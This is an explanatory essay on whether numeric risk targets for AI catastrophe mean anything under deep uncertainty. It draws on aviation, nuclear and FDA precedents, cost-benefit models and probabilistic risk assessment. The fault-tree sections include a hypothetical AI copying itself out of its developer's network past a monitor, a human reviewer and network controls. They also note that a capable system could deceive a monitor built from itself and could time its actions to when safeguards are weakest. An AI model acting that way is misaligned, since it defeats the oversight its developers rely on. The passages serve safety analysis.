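# Whether numeric reliability targets for AI alignment are meaningful under deep uncertainty

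## What a target such as one in a million states

A numeric reliability target is the maximum probability or rate of failure allowed for a system. Regulators set such targets for aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and rocket launches, where a single failure can kill many people. Some researchers and policy writers now propose them for artificial intelligence. They argue that before anyone builds or releases an AI system more capable than the people overseeing it, its developers should get the chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure, such as one in a million. Critics answer that nobody can estimate such a chance, so the figure gives a false impression of precision.

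Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines alignment as the technical problem of ensuring that the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems remain acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack and in conditions unlike those of their training. Superhuman AI means systems that outperform human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of human civilisation, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual worry is that an AI, even without malice, pursues a goal that captures human intentions badly and does enormous damage as a by-product. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats catastrophe as a matter of degree, so anyone who sets a target must also decide how bad an outcome has to be before it counts.

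### Four uses of one figure

The best-known figure of this type comes from aviation. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

An engineer who designs a control system to meet that figure uses it as a design target, which is an instruction to the engineer rather than a claim about how often aircraft fail. If the engineer's team then analyses the finished system and concludes that it will fail about twice in ten billion hours, that figure is an estimate of the actual probability, and it may be wrong. Testing can supply a verified bound, an upper limit on the failure rate that the evidence supports at a stated confidence. For example, three thousand independent trials without a failure support the statement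 that the system fails less than about once in a thousand trials, at 95% confidence. They don't support anything much stronger, however good the system is. An official who refuses to certify any aircraft whose estimated risk exceeds one in a billion uses that figure as a decision threshold.

Writers on AI usually call this kind of decision threshold a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues define it as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, which distinguishes the limit from the estimate. There may be more than one limit. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, operators must reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

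An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. If a critic shows that a company's estimate of one in ten million rests on a guess, the estimate loses its support, but society may still be right to demand a risk that low. Someone else may object that one in a million is too lax a target, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That objection doesn't affect the accuracy of any estimate. The complaint that testers can't get below one in a thousand applies to the bound they can verify, and the true rate may be far lower.

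In practice, the uses do depend on each other. Nobody can apply a threshold without a credible estimate or bound to compare with it. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, although they consider risk thresholds more principled. Capability thresholds limit what an AI system can do, as a proxy for limiting risk, and companies can use the risk threshold to help decide where to set them. A lack of good estimates therefore prevents direct use of a decision threshold but does not make the number meaningless.

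### The unit of exposure

A probability of failure means nothing until someone states the exposure it covers. Aviation counts flight-hours and the nuclear industry counts reactor-years. If p is the chance of failure in one unit of exposure, the chance of getting through that unit safely is 1 − p. Over n units, provided that the chance stays the same and the units are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

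1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is small, this comes to roughly n × p. The same "one in a million" then gives very different results:

| One in a million per… | Total exposure | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | a century | 0.0001 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| day | a century | 0.037 | about 1 in 28 |
| hour | a century | 0.88 | about 58% |
| task | a billion tasks | 1,000 | practically certain |

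AI systems work fast, so a figure per operation can mislead badly. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) applies an error rate of one in a billion per operation to a system making 1,000 decisions a second. On average, such a system would fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. But the paper counts each of these failures as catastrophic, and very few individual decisions by a real system could cause a catastrophe. The example is better evidence that the operation is a poor unit for reliability targets than that the required reliability is out of reach.

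The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful when the system is software, because copies of one model share the same flaws. At the extreme, a billion tasks might either all succeed or all fail. The chance of any failure would then be one in a million, but if one task failed, all billion would. The expected number of failures is 1,000 whether the tasks are independent or fail together, so the same per-task figure is compatible with many separate accidents or with a remote chance of total failure. It doesn't determine the chance that a harm happens at least once, which is what matters if nobody can recover from it.

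The range of harms that a figure covers matters as much as the period. US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the stated limit more than tripled. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem with choosing the period for AI. A limit on harm within twelve months would suit the business year, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

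### Frequency and credence

The table treats one in a million as a frequency, meaning how often an event happens over many comparable trials, as in an insurer's death rates. Probability also commonly means credence, a degree of belief in an event that may happen once or never. A voter who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning next week's election is reporting a credence, since that election will happen only once.

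Frequencies are hard to apply to events of this sort. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin never tossed has no frequency at all. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who accepted the consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

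A transition to superhuman AI is a single case. A bad enough failure would leave nobody to run a second trial, and a success would be consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in three. Theoretical models have not supplied the missing probability. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) works out which combinations of parameters would satisfy a condition for coexistence, but warns that the share of combinations that do so is not the probability of coexistence in the real world. One parameter, the chance of a shock that wipes out AI systems left without restoration, is highly uncertain because there is no series of such events to estimate it from.

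*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different argument. It proves that catastrophic outcomes are possible for a wide class of alignment tests, but doesn't show how likely they are. Estimating that probability requires a prior, a starting distribution over the goals an AI might end up with. A natural candidate gives simpler goals more weight. But simplicity depends on the reference computer used to measure it, and changing that computer can make the probability of a given goal as large or as small as one likes.

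The remaining interpretation is credence, or degree of belief. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reported a credence when he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and so did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he gave 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects both figures. Some philosophers would object that single events can have objective chances too, because a physical situation has a propensity, a real tendency of a certain strength, to produce an outcome on one particular occasion. Critics reply that nobody can test a claim about a single-case propensity. Even if a transition to superhuman AI had a true chance of disaster, people could only hold beliefs about its size.

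A one-in-a-million target for the transition can limit somebody's degree of belief in disaster, but not the frequency of failure, because there won't be a million transitions. It then matters a great deal whose belief is used. On the most permissive view of credence, a person's beliefs need only obey the laws of probability and change properly with new evidence, so a developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten million and a critic who puts it at one in five could both meet the standard. Stricter views hold that the evidence largely fixes what a rational person should believe. On those views the target constrains more, if the evidence is rich enough to fix a belief at all.

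### Deep uncertainty and false precision

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too nearly unique. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, of which he wrote, "We simply do not know." Keynes had long held that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people cannot always even say which of two probabilities is larger. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, for example, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not.

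The modern term is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value to place on the outcomes. The first two conditions matter most for reliability targets. Later writers treat uncertainty as a scale. Near one end, people can attach probabilities to outcomes; further along, they can only list a few plausible futures; at the far end, they know only that they do not know. Advanced AI may lie close to the far end. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that advanced AI goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, because analysts cannot even list the harmful events whose probabilities they want to estimate. They still propose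 a way to produce numbers, in which one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probabilities and losses.

Knight remarked, however, that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because the person forms an opinion of the odds and acts on it either way. Knight thought people rarely face such an isolated case, except when a decision puts their whole fortune or life at stake.

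False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. An analyst does this by reporting a risk of 3.7 in ten million when the evidence is too weak to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a billion. Rounding to "one in a million" would still be falsely precise, because it excludes one in a thousand. The criticism applies mainly to estimates. A target sets a limit and doesn't describe evidence, just as a speed limit doesn't describe how fast people drive, so a target can be badly chosen without being falsely precise. But a strict target can encourage false precision in estimates, because a developer who must show a risk below one in a million has a strong incentive to produce an estimate that low.

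### The dispute

Critics of numeric targets for alignment say that the conditions that make such figures workable elsewhere are missing. Navaie accepts the aviation figure as a design target and a motivating analogy, but denies that alignment can adopt the same type of number, because alignment has no actuarial record or well-defined list of failure modes, and the systems keep changing. Navaie would instead carry over the principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the worse and less reversible the possible failure is. Other critics worry about how numbers affect the people who use them. Lempert (2025), writing about policy in general in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under deep uncertainty the usual prediction-based methods can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. A company could also exploit loose estimates to get the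 result it wants, and the number would make that result look respectable.

Defenders of numeric targets argue that a company that releases a powerful system accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. Keynes observed that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had done the calculation, and defenders would rather have it done openly, so that others can criticize it. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, and a common unit lets it compare different dangers, for example those from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues, who make these last two arguments, grant that present estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so for now they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them.

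## Where the proposed figures come from

People who propose a limit on the risk from AI have mostly copied it from another industry, set it at a small fraction of a risk people already face, or derived it by weighing the technology's expected benefits against the expected loss.

### Borrowing from regulated industries

Aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour began as rough arithmetic for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the history in an appendix. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and guessed that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to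 check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways for a systems failure to be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

The FAA took over this approach in 1982 and has left the values unchanged.

Two of the three inputs are round numbers that nobody measured closely. The International Federation of Airworthiness also gives a different account of the middle step, in which systems were causing about four accidents per ten million hours and regulators set the limit at one to improve safety. On that account the target would have required a fourfold improvement, whereas in the FAA's version it roughly matched what aircraft already achieved.

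The figure is also less strict than it seems. It applies to one failure condition at a time, so the limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is one in ten million per hour. An AI system that ran continuously for a century at the combined limit would have about an 8% chance of at least one catastrophe.

The FAA's safety rule does not rely on a probability target alone. With narrow exceptions, it also forbids designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA doesn't require a probability where nobody can work one out. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. AI alignment arguably has more in common with evacuation equipment than with a hydraulic pump, and a badly chosen goal shared by every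 copy of a model looks a lot like a single failure.

The FAA keeps the 1960s values because aircraft built to them and to the rest of its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service, whereas AI has no such record.

Koessler et al. and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both cite the aviation figure alongside the UK nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. The nuclear limits seem easier to transfer to AI because they refer to a person's yearly risk of death from any cause inside the plant. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. But a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together. HSE, the British safety regulator that published the reasoning behind the limits, says other industries have adopted the approach, but the same limits don't apply to every risk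 because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known argument of this type about AI. In December 2025 he told the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. This range fits a 10% risk spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year. A one-off risk of 10% would be ten million times higher than one in 100 million.

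It is hard to dispute Russell's argument that the limit for extinction should be lower than for a meltdown, since extinction is worse, but it is less clear how much lower. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell started from a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, ten times higher than one in 10 million, and arrived at the same one in 100 million for extinction. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000. If the limit fell in proportion to deaths, starting from one in 10 million, it would be roughly one in eight trillion a year.

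### A fraction of the risk people already face

Russell has also justified the figure by comparing the risk from AI with the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that, in testimony of 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said the risk from AI should be comparable to that background risk or lower. He put the level that humanity would accept at about one in 100 million per year.

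In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed judging new risks against existing ones, as Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* explains. He separated the risks people choose, such as rock climbing, from those others impose on them. For most of the world's population, the risk from advanced AI is imposed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned the idea into a formula in 1986, when it adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near the plant. It set the same percentage limit for their risk of dying from cancer. Accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the first limit is about one in two million a year. The rule can be applied without putting a price on lives or electricity, and people living near the plant can understand it.

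Applied to AI, though, the result depends on which background risk someone chooses:

- About one person in 130 dies each year worldwide, from all causes. A thousandth of that is one in 130,000 a year.
- If Russell's one in 100 million a year is the natural risk of extinction, a thousandth of it is one in 100 billion. Russell asks only that AI be no worse than the background, which is a thousand times more lenient than the nuclear rule.
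- Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction, or something close to it, by 2100 at 5%, of which about three percentage points come from AI. A thousandth of the remaining two points is one in 50,000 for the whole period.

Oddly, the last of these lets AI developers add more risk when people are more likely to destroy themselves by other means.

The figure of one in a million also began as a level too small to matter, and *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) describes how its meaning changed. In 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries, and the government asked the National Cancer Institute how to decide which substances were safe. Ray Bryan and Nathan Mantel, a statistician at the institute, published a method for animal testing in 1961. They needed a definition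 of "safe" to calculate how many animals a test required, so they assumed a one in 100 million chance of developing cancer. Mantel later told Kelly's team, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that number in 1973 for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. Its final rule in 1977 loosened the figure a hundredfold, to one in a million over a lifetime of exposure. The FDA called this level "essentially zero", meaning that regulators need not look into anything below it, and stated that it was not an acceptable level of residue. It asked for public comment on the threshold and received two responses to the proposed rules. Other agencies then adopted the one-in-a-million figure for pesticides and hazardous waste sites, often as the most risk they would accept. Kelly compares this to making one mile per hour, the slowest speed an instrument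 can detect, the speed limit on a motorway. When Kelly's team rang federal and state agencies that used the figure, no official could say where it came from.

Kelly, a toxicologist, was arguing that the standard made waste clean-ups needlessly expensive. The paper also cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators in practice tolerated a risk of around one in 10,000, and reports that target risks for arsenic differed a million-fold between rules at the same agency.

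The history matters for AI because "one in a million" sounds like established safety practice. The FDA's figure is a person's extra chance of cancer over a lifetime, or about one in 70 million a year, which happens to be close to Russell's limit. The British nuclear figure is a yearly risk of death, so it is about 70 times more lenient. Neither regulator was considering an event that could kill everyone at once.

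### Weighing the gain against the loss

Neither of the first two methods asks what people get in return for the risk. Cost-benefit analysis does. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, G the gain if all goes well and L the loss if it doesn't. The gamble is worth taking on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

When the gain from advanced AI (G) is small next to the loss from a catastrophe (L), the probability of catastrophe (p) must be below about G/L. If advanced AI would make life better by an amount worth 10% of the value of everyone now alive, and a catastrophe would destroy all of that value, the highest acceptable risk is about 10%. If extinction would be 10,000 times worse than this because it would also prevent the lives of future generations, the limit falls to one in 100,000.

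The second calculation enlarges the loss but not the gain. If future generations would also live lives that are 10% better, the gain grows 10,000-fold as well, and the limit goes back to 10%. Counting only the present generation's gain makes sense if the choice is between building the technology now and building it later with more care. Future generations would then get the benefits either way, and building it sooner would help only the people alive today.

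Economists have worked out more detailed versions. In 2024, Charles Jones described a case in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Jones's scale gives death a value of 0 and a year of life at today's consumption a value of 6. In one version, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Each extra year of AI adds 0.1 to the value of every later year and puts 1% of that value at risk. The two effects balance after 40 years, when a year of life is worth 10. By then the total chance of extinction has reached about one in three, and people, if they have survived, are 55 times richer than today.

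In another version the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, so no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. People should then stop using AI after about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4%. The two versions assume the same technology and danger, and differ only in how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question for a benevolent planner acting for all humanity. Assuming that the value of extra consumption levels off, they find that the planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28%. If extinction is assigned a value of zero, the highest acceptable risk is the share by which AI raises the total value of the future, so a limit of 0.28% implies that a fully automated economy with explosive growth is worth only about 0.3% more than ordinary life. Anyone who expects AI to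 cure most diseases may find that gain too small. The planner never accepts a risk that continues year after year, because a constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end. At one in 1,000 a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. Growiec and Prettner accept that the result can reverse if the value of consumption has no upper bound, as in Jones's first version. Even then, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

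All of these calculations compare AI with a future in which nobody builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, rejects that comparison. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept an AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought the alternative was almost certain death. He also argued that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the risk below certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably get it below 5% with little more work.

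Under the formula, if holding back leaves a chance q of the same catastrophe, building is safer whenever p is below q, even if it brings no other benefit. Growiec and Prettner list Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk as above 95%, and if q is that high, building with a 50% risk is much safer than holding back. The reasoning is valid but easy to abuse. Russell told Whitworth that the head of one AI company described the field as an arms race that no single company can leave. Every company in that position can justify a large risk by pointing to its rivals, even though all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

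### How far apart the answers lie

The limits use different units, so the table converts each to the total chance of catastrophe it would allow. For limits stated as rates, that total covers a century.

| Basis of the limit | As stated | Total chance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of Russell's background risk | 1 in 100 billion per year | 1 in a billion |
| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
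| Cost-benefit, with future lives counted only in the loss | 1 in 100,000, once | 1 in 100,000 |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.28%, once | 0.28% |
| Aviation, all systems on one aircraft | 1 in 10 million per hour | 8% |
| Jones, value of wealth without a ceiling | 1% per year for 40 years | 33% |
| Yudkowsky | 50%, once | 50% |

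The highest limit is about 500 million times the lowest. The aviation and nuclear rows come from rules for much smaller accidents, but dropping them would not narrow the range. Better measurements of AI systems wouldn't narrow it much either, because most of the disagreement is about whether future people count, how much additional wealth is worth, and what happens if nobody builds the technology.

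The exact digits in any one of these limits therefore mean very little. Targets of one in a million and one in three million differ by a factor of three, while reasonable methods give values for the same quantity that span eight or nine powers of ten. Aviation regulators read their own figure loosely. For example, FAA guidance allows a calculated three in a billion to count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

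The limits' orders of magnitude are still informative. The chief executives whose estimates Whitworth collects put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, above every limit in the table except the last two. To accept a risk that high, someone has to believe either that great wealth keeps its value without limit or that disaster is likely anyway, and other people can examine and reject either claim.

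Who sets the figure may matter more than the method used. Stuart Russell, interviewed for NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, called on governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, and Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate people to do so. No government has settled on such a level for AI catastrophe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of a tolerance accepted by society has let developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes companies' own standard method, which bases the limit on how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. That works for a firm's own losses but gives no weight to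 other people's.

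## How risk analysis builds a small probability from its parts

To apply one of these limits, engineers must first estimate the risk of a particular system. They can't count catastrophes that have never happened, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into chains of smaller events and combines their probabilities. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) traces such methods to US aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s, and the nuclear industry first used them on a large scale in a 1975 study of reactor accidents.

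### Event trees and fault trees

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. By "probability" they meant a degree of belief. They therefore thought it was a misunderstanding to say that analysts can't use probability when they have too little data. They saw probability, unlike statistics, as a way to handle a lack of data.

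Apostolakis (2003) explains in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* that analysts start with the outcomes they want to avoid, such as the loss of a spacecraft's crew, and list the disturbances that could lead there if nothing stopped them. An event tree follows one disturbance forwards and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. If several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that the causes are independent. If any one cause is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

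Suppose an AI system tries to copy itself out of its developer's network. The event tree might branch at three safeguards: a program that monitors the system's actions, an engineer who reviews them, and network controls that block the transfer. The copy gets out only if all three fail. An analyst can then use a fault tree to estimate each safeguard's failure rate. If the log fails to reach the engineer 2 times in 1,000, and the engineer misreads it 8 times in 1,000, the review fails about 1 time in 100.

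Analysts take these rates from past records where possible and otherwise from expert judgment. Because the rates are uncertain, analysts usually give each one a range. A computer draws a value from each range, combines the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total. Apostolakis thinks nobody should use the results until independent experts have reviewed them.

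### When safeguards fail together

If each of the three safeguards fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. The method is attractive because it requires far less testing. About 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure would roughly support the 1-in-100 figures, while testing the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about three million attempts.

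The independence assumption does nearly all the work. Suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that defeats all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that everything fails is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.009)³ ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The risk has risen a thousandfold, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before and would give the same results if someone tested it alone. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. On paper, with independence assumed, it would cut the risk to one in 100 million, but the real figure would stay at about 1 in 1,000. To keep the total near one in a million, shared causes would have to account for no more than about one in 10,000 failures of each safeguard, and a few hundred tests can't show that.

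Failures in the AI example could share a cause. The developer might build the monitor from the same model that it monitors, or the engineer might rely on the monitor's summary of what happened. A system capable enough to deceive one of them might deceive both. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent. They consider this assumption rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a risk model grows, because five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45.

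### The spread around the total

Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number could not fully express a risk. They wanted an analysis to give the whole range of possible damage, along with the analyst's uncertainty about each probability. The size of that uncertainty affects whether a system meets a target.

Suppose an analysis gives a median risk of one in a million, so the true rate is as likely to be above that figure as below it. Its 95th percentile is 100 times higher, at one in 10,000, which leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is worse still. Suppose also that the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Multiplying many independent uncertain factors tends to produce this shape. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

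σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 50 × median

The mean risk is therefore about one in 20,000. A developer with a target of one in a million would just meet it using the median but miss it by a factor of 50 using the mean. The choice between median and mean hardly matters when the evidence is good. If the 95th percentile were only twice the median, the mean would be about 9% above the median.

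For a single decision with a catastrophic downside, the target should apply to the mean risk. An analyst might be 90% sure that a system is perfectly safe and 10% sure that it has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The median risk is then zero, which would satisfy any target. But the mean risk is 0.1%, and anyone who lets the system run accepts that chance of catastrophe.

The drawback is that the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the distribution, which analysts know least about. In the lognormal example, the top 5% of possible values contribute almost 90% of the mean. If the analyst lowered the 95th percentile from 100 times the median to 30 times, the mean would drop from 50 times the median to about 8. A developer could therefore meet a target on the mean by claiming slightly more confidence, so someone independent also needs to check the upper end of the range.

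### An estimate of 1.6%

The same issues affect how to interpret *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The essay used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen for people to lose control of AI permanently. In a survey for the essay, 42 people from online communities interested in the subject estimated how likely each step was if advanced AI existed and the earlier steps had occurred.

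| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build advanced AI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
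| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

The author argued that multiplying averages hides how much respondents disagree. So the author had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't compensate because a probability can't exceed 100%. More than half the results came out below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the results, which a few high values affect much less than they affect the ordinary mean.

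Readers objected to that choice of average. The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.7%, and by the reasoning above it is the better guide for someone deciding whether to take the gamble. About 7.6% of the results exceeded 35%, and these alone imply an overall risk of at least 2.7%, which is higher than the headline estimate. The author replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, but that the distribution matters more than any summary of it.

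Another objection was that the method treated each person's answers as independent. Imagine an optimist who gives each of six steps 20% and a pessimist who gives each 95%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of about 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the mean falls to 3.6% and the median to 0.7%, because the mixing creates imaginary respondents who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. With the real responses, keeping each person's six answers together raised the ordinary mean to about 17% but the geometric mean only to 2.3%. The author accepted that correlation between answers was the method's most serious weakness.

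The model's structure also affects the result. It covers one route to catastrophe and requires every step along it, so each added uncertain step lowers the total. A critic could just as easily list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of success would be 26% and the risk 74%. The essay shows convincingly that averages can hide much disagreement, but its low estimate depends more on how the author combined the answers than on any evidence about AI.

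### What the trees leave out

An analysis can also go wrong by omitting scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the 1975 reactor study who worried only about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. They conceded the point but denied that it was a reason to reject reactors, since any alternative, including doing nothing, also has unforeseen consequences. They suggested adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and basing its probability on the available evidence, including the fact that no such accident had yet happened.

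Reactors have run for years, so their operating record gives some evidence about failures that analysts didn't list. There is very little such evidence for superhuman AI, because nobody has operated any. If an analyst gives the category of "other" failures a probability of one in 10,000, the total can't fall below that, however good the safeguards are. The result would then rest on a guess about unknown failures, even before the analyst allowed for a mistake in the analysis as a whole.

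People are difficult to model too. Apostolakis says that analysts have adequate guidance on mistakes in routine work, such as maintenance, but handle mistakes during an accident badly, especially when operators make the accident worse. Analysts also leave out the rescues that crews often improvise and the effect of an organisation's safety culture.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI system, unlike a reactor, may discover and exploit ways to fail that its designers never considered. If it could also choose when to act, which a valve can't, it would act when the safeguards were weakest, and their average failure rate would understate the danger.

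Analysts may also use inputs without justifying them. In March 1983, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) produced a fault tree for the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. It assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and four in a billion to the computer selecting the wrong mode. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) found no justification for either number in AECL's report. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining ones from the analysis, so the figures apparently covered only hardware faults and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

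Eleven Therac-25 machines went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died. Programming errors played an important part. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error that lay behind two of the overdoses, but it had hardware interlocks that worked regardless of the software, and it injured nobody. AECL had not duplicated all of these interlocks on the Therac-25, and relied more on software. The tiny probabilities were therefore not estimates of the danger that hurt people, although a reader who saw "computer" and "one in 100 billion" in the same box could easily have thought they were.

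After the accidents, AECL did a new analysis, which Leveson and Turner discuss in a sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. This time the company gave every software fault the same failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour. They compare this to using one rate for every possible failure of a car. Many of the fault trees included a computer malfunction, so their totals depended on this rate. Leveson and Turner still agree with AECL that the trees were useful for showing which failures, alone or together, could cause harm. The analysis led to ten hardware changes, and the most important were interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

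### Ranking weaknesses without trusting the total

Apostolakis defends PRA in general on similar grounds, arguing that analysts do it to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most. Engineers using an older method had identified 313 scenarios for the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units and placed 106 of them on a list of critical items. In an early PRA of the units, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were missing from that list. At the Tooele incinerator for chemical weapons, analysts found during construction that vapour could build up in a furnace airlock and ignite, so engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

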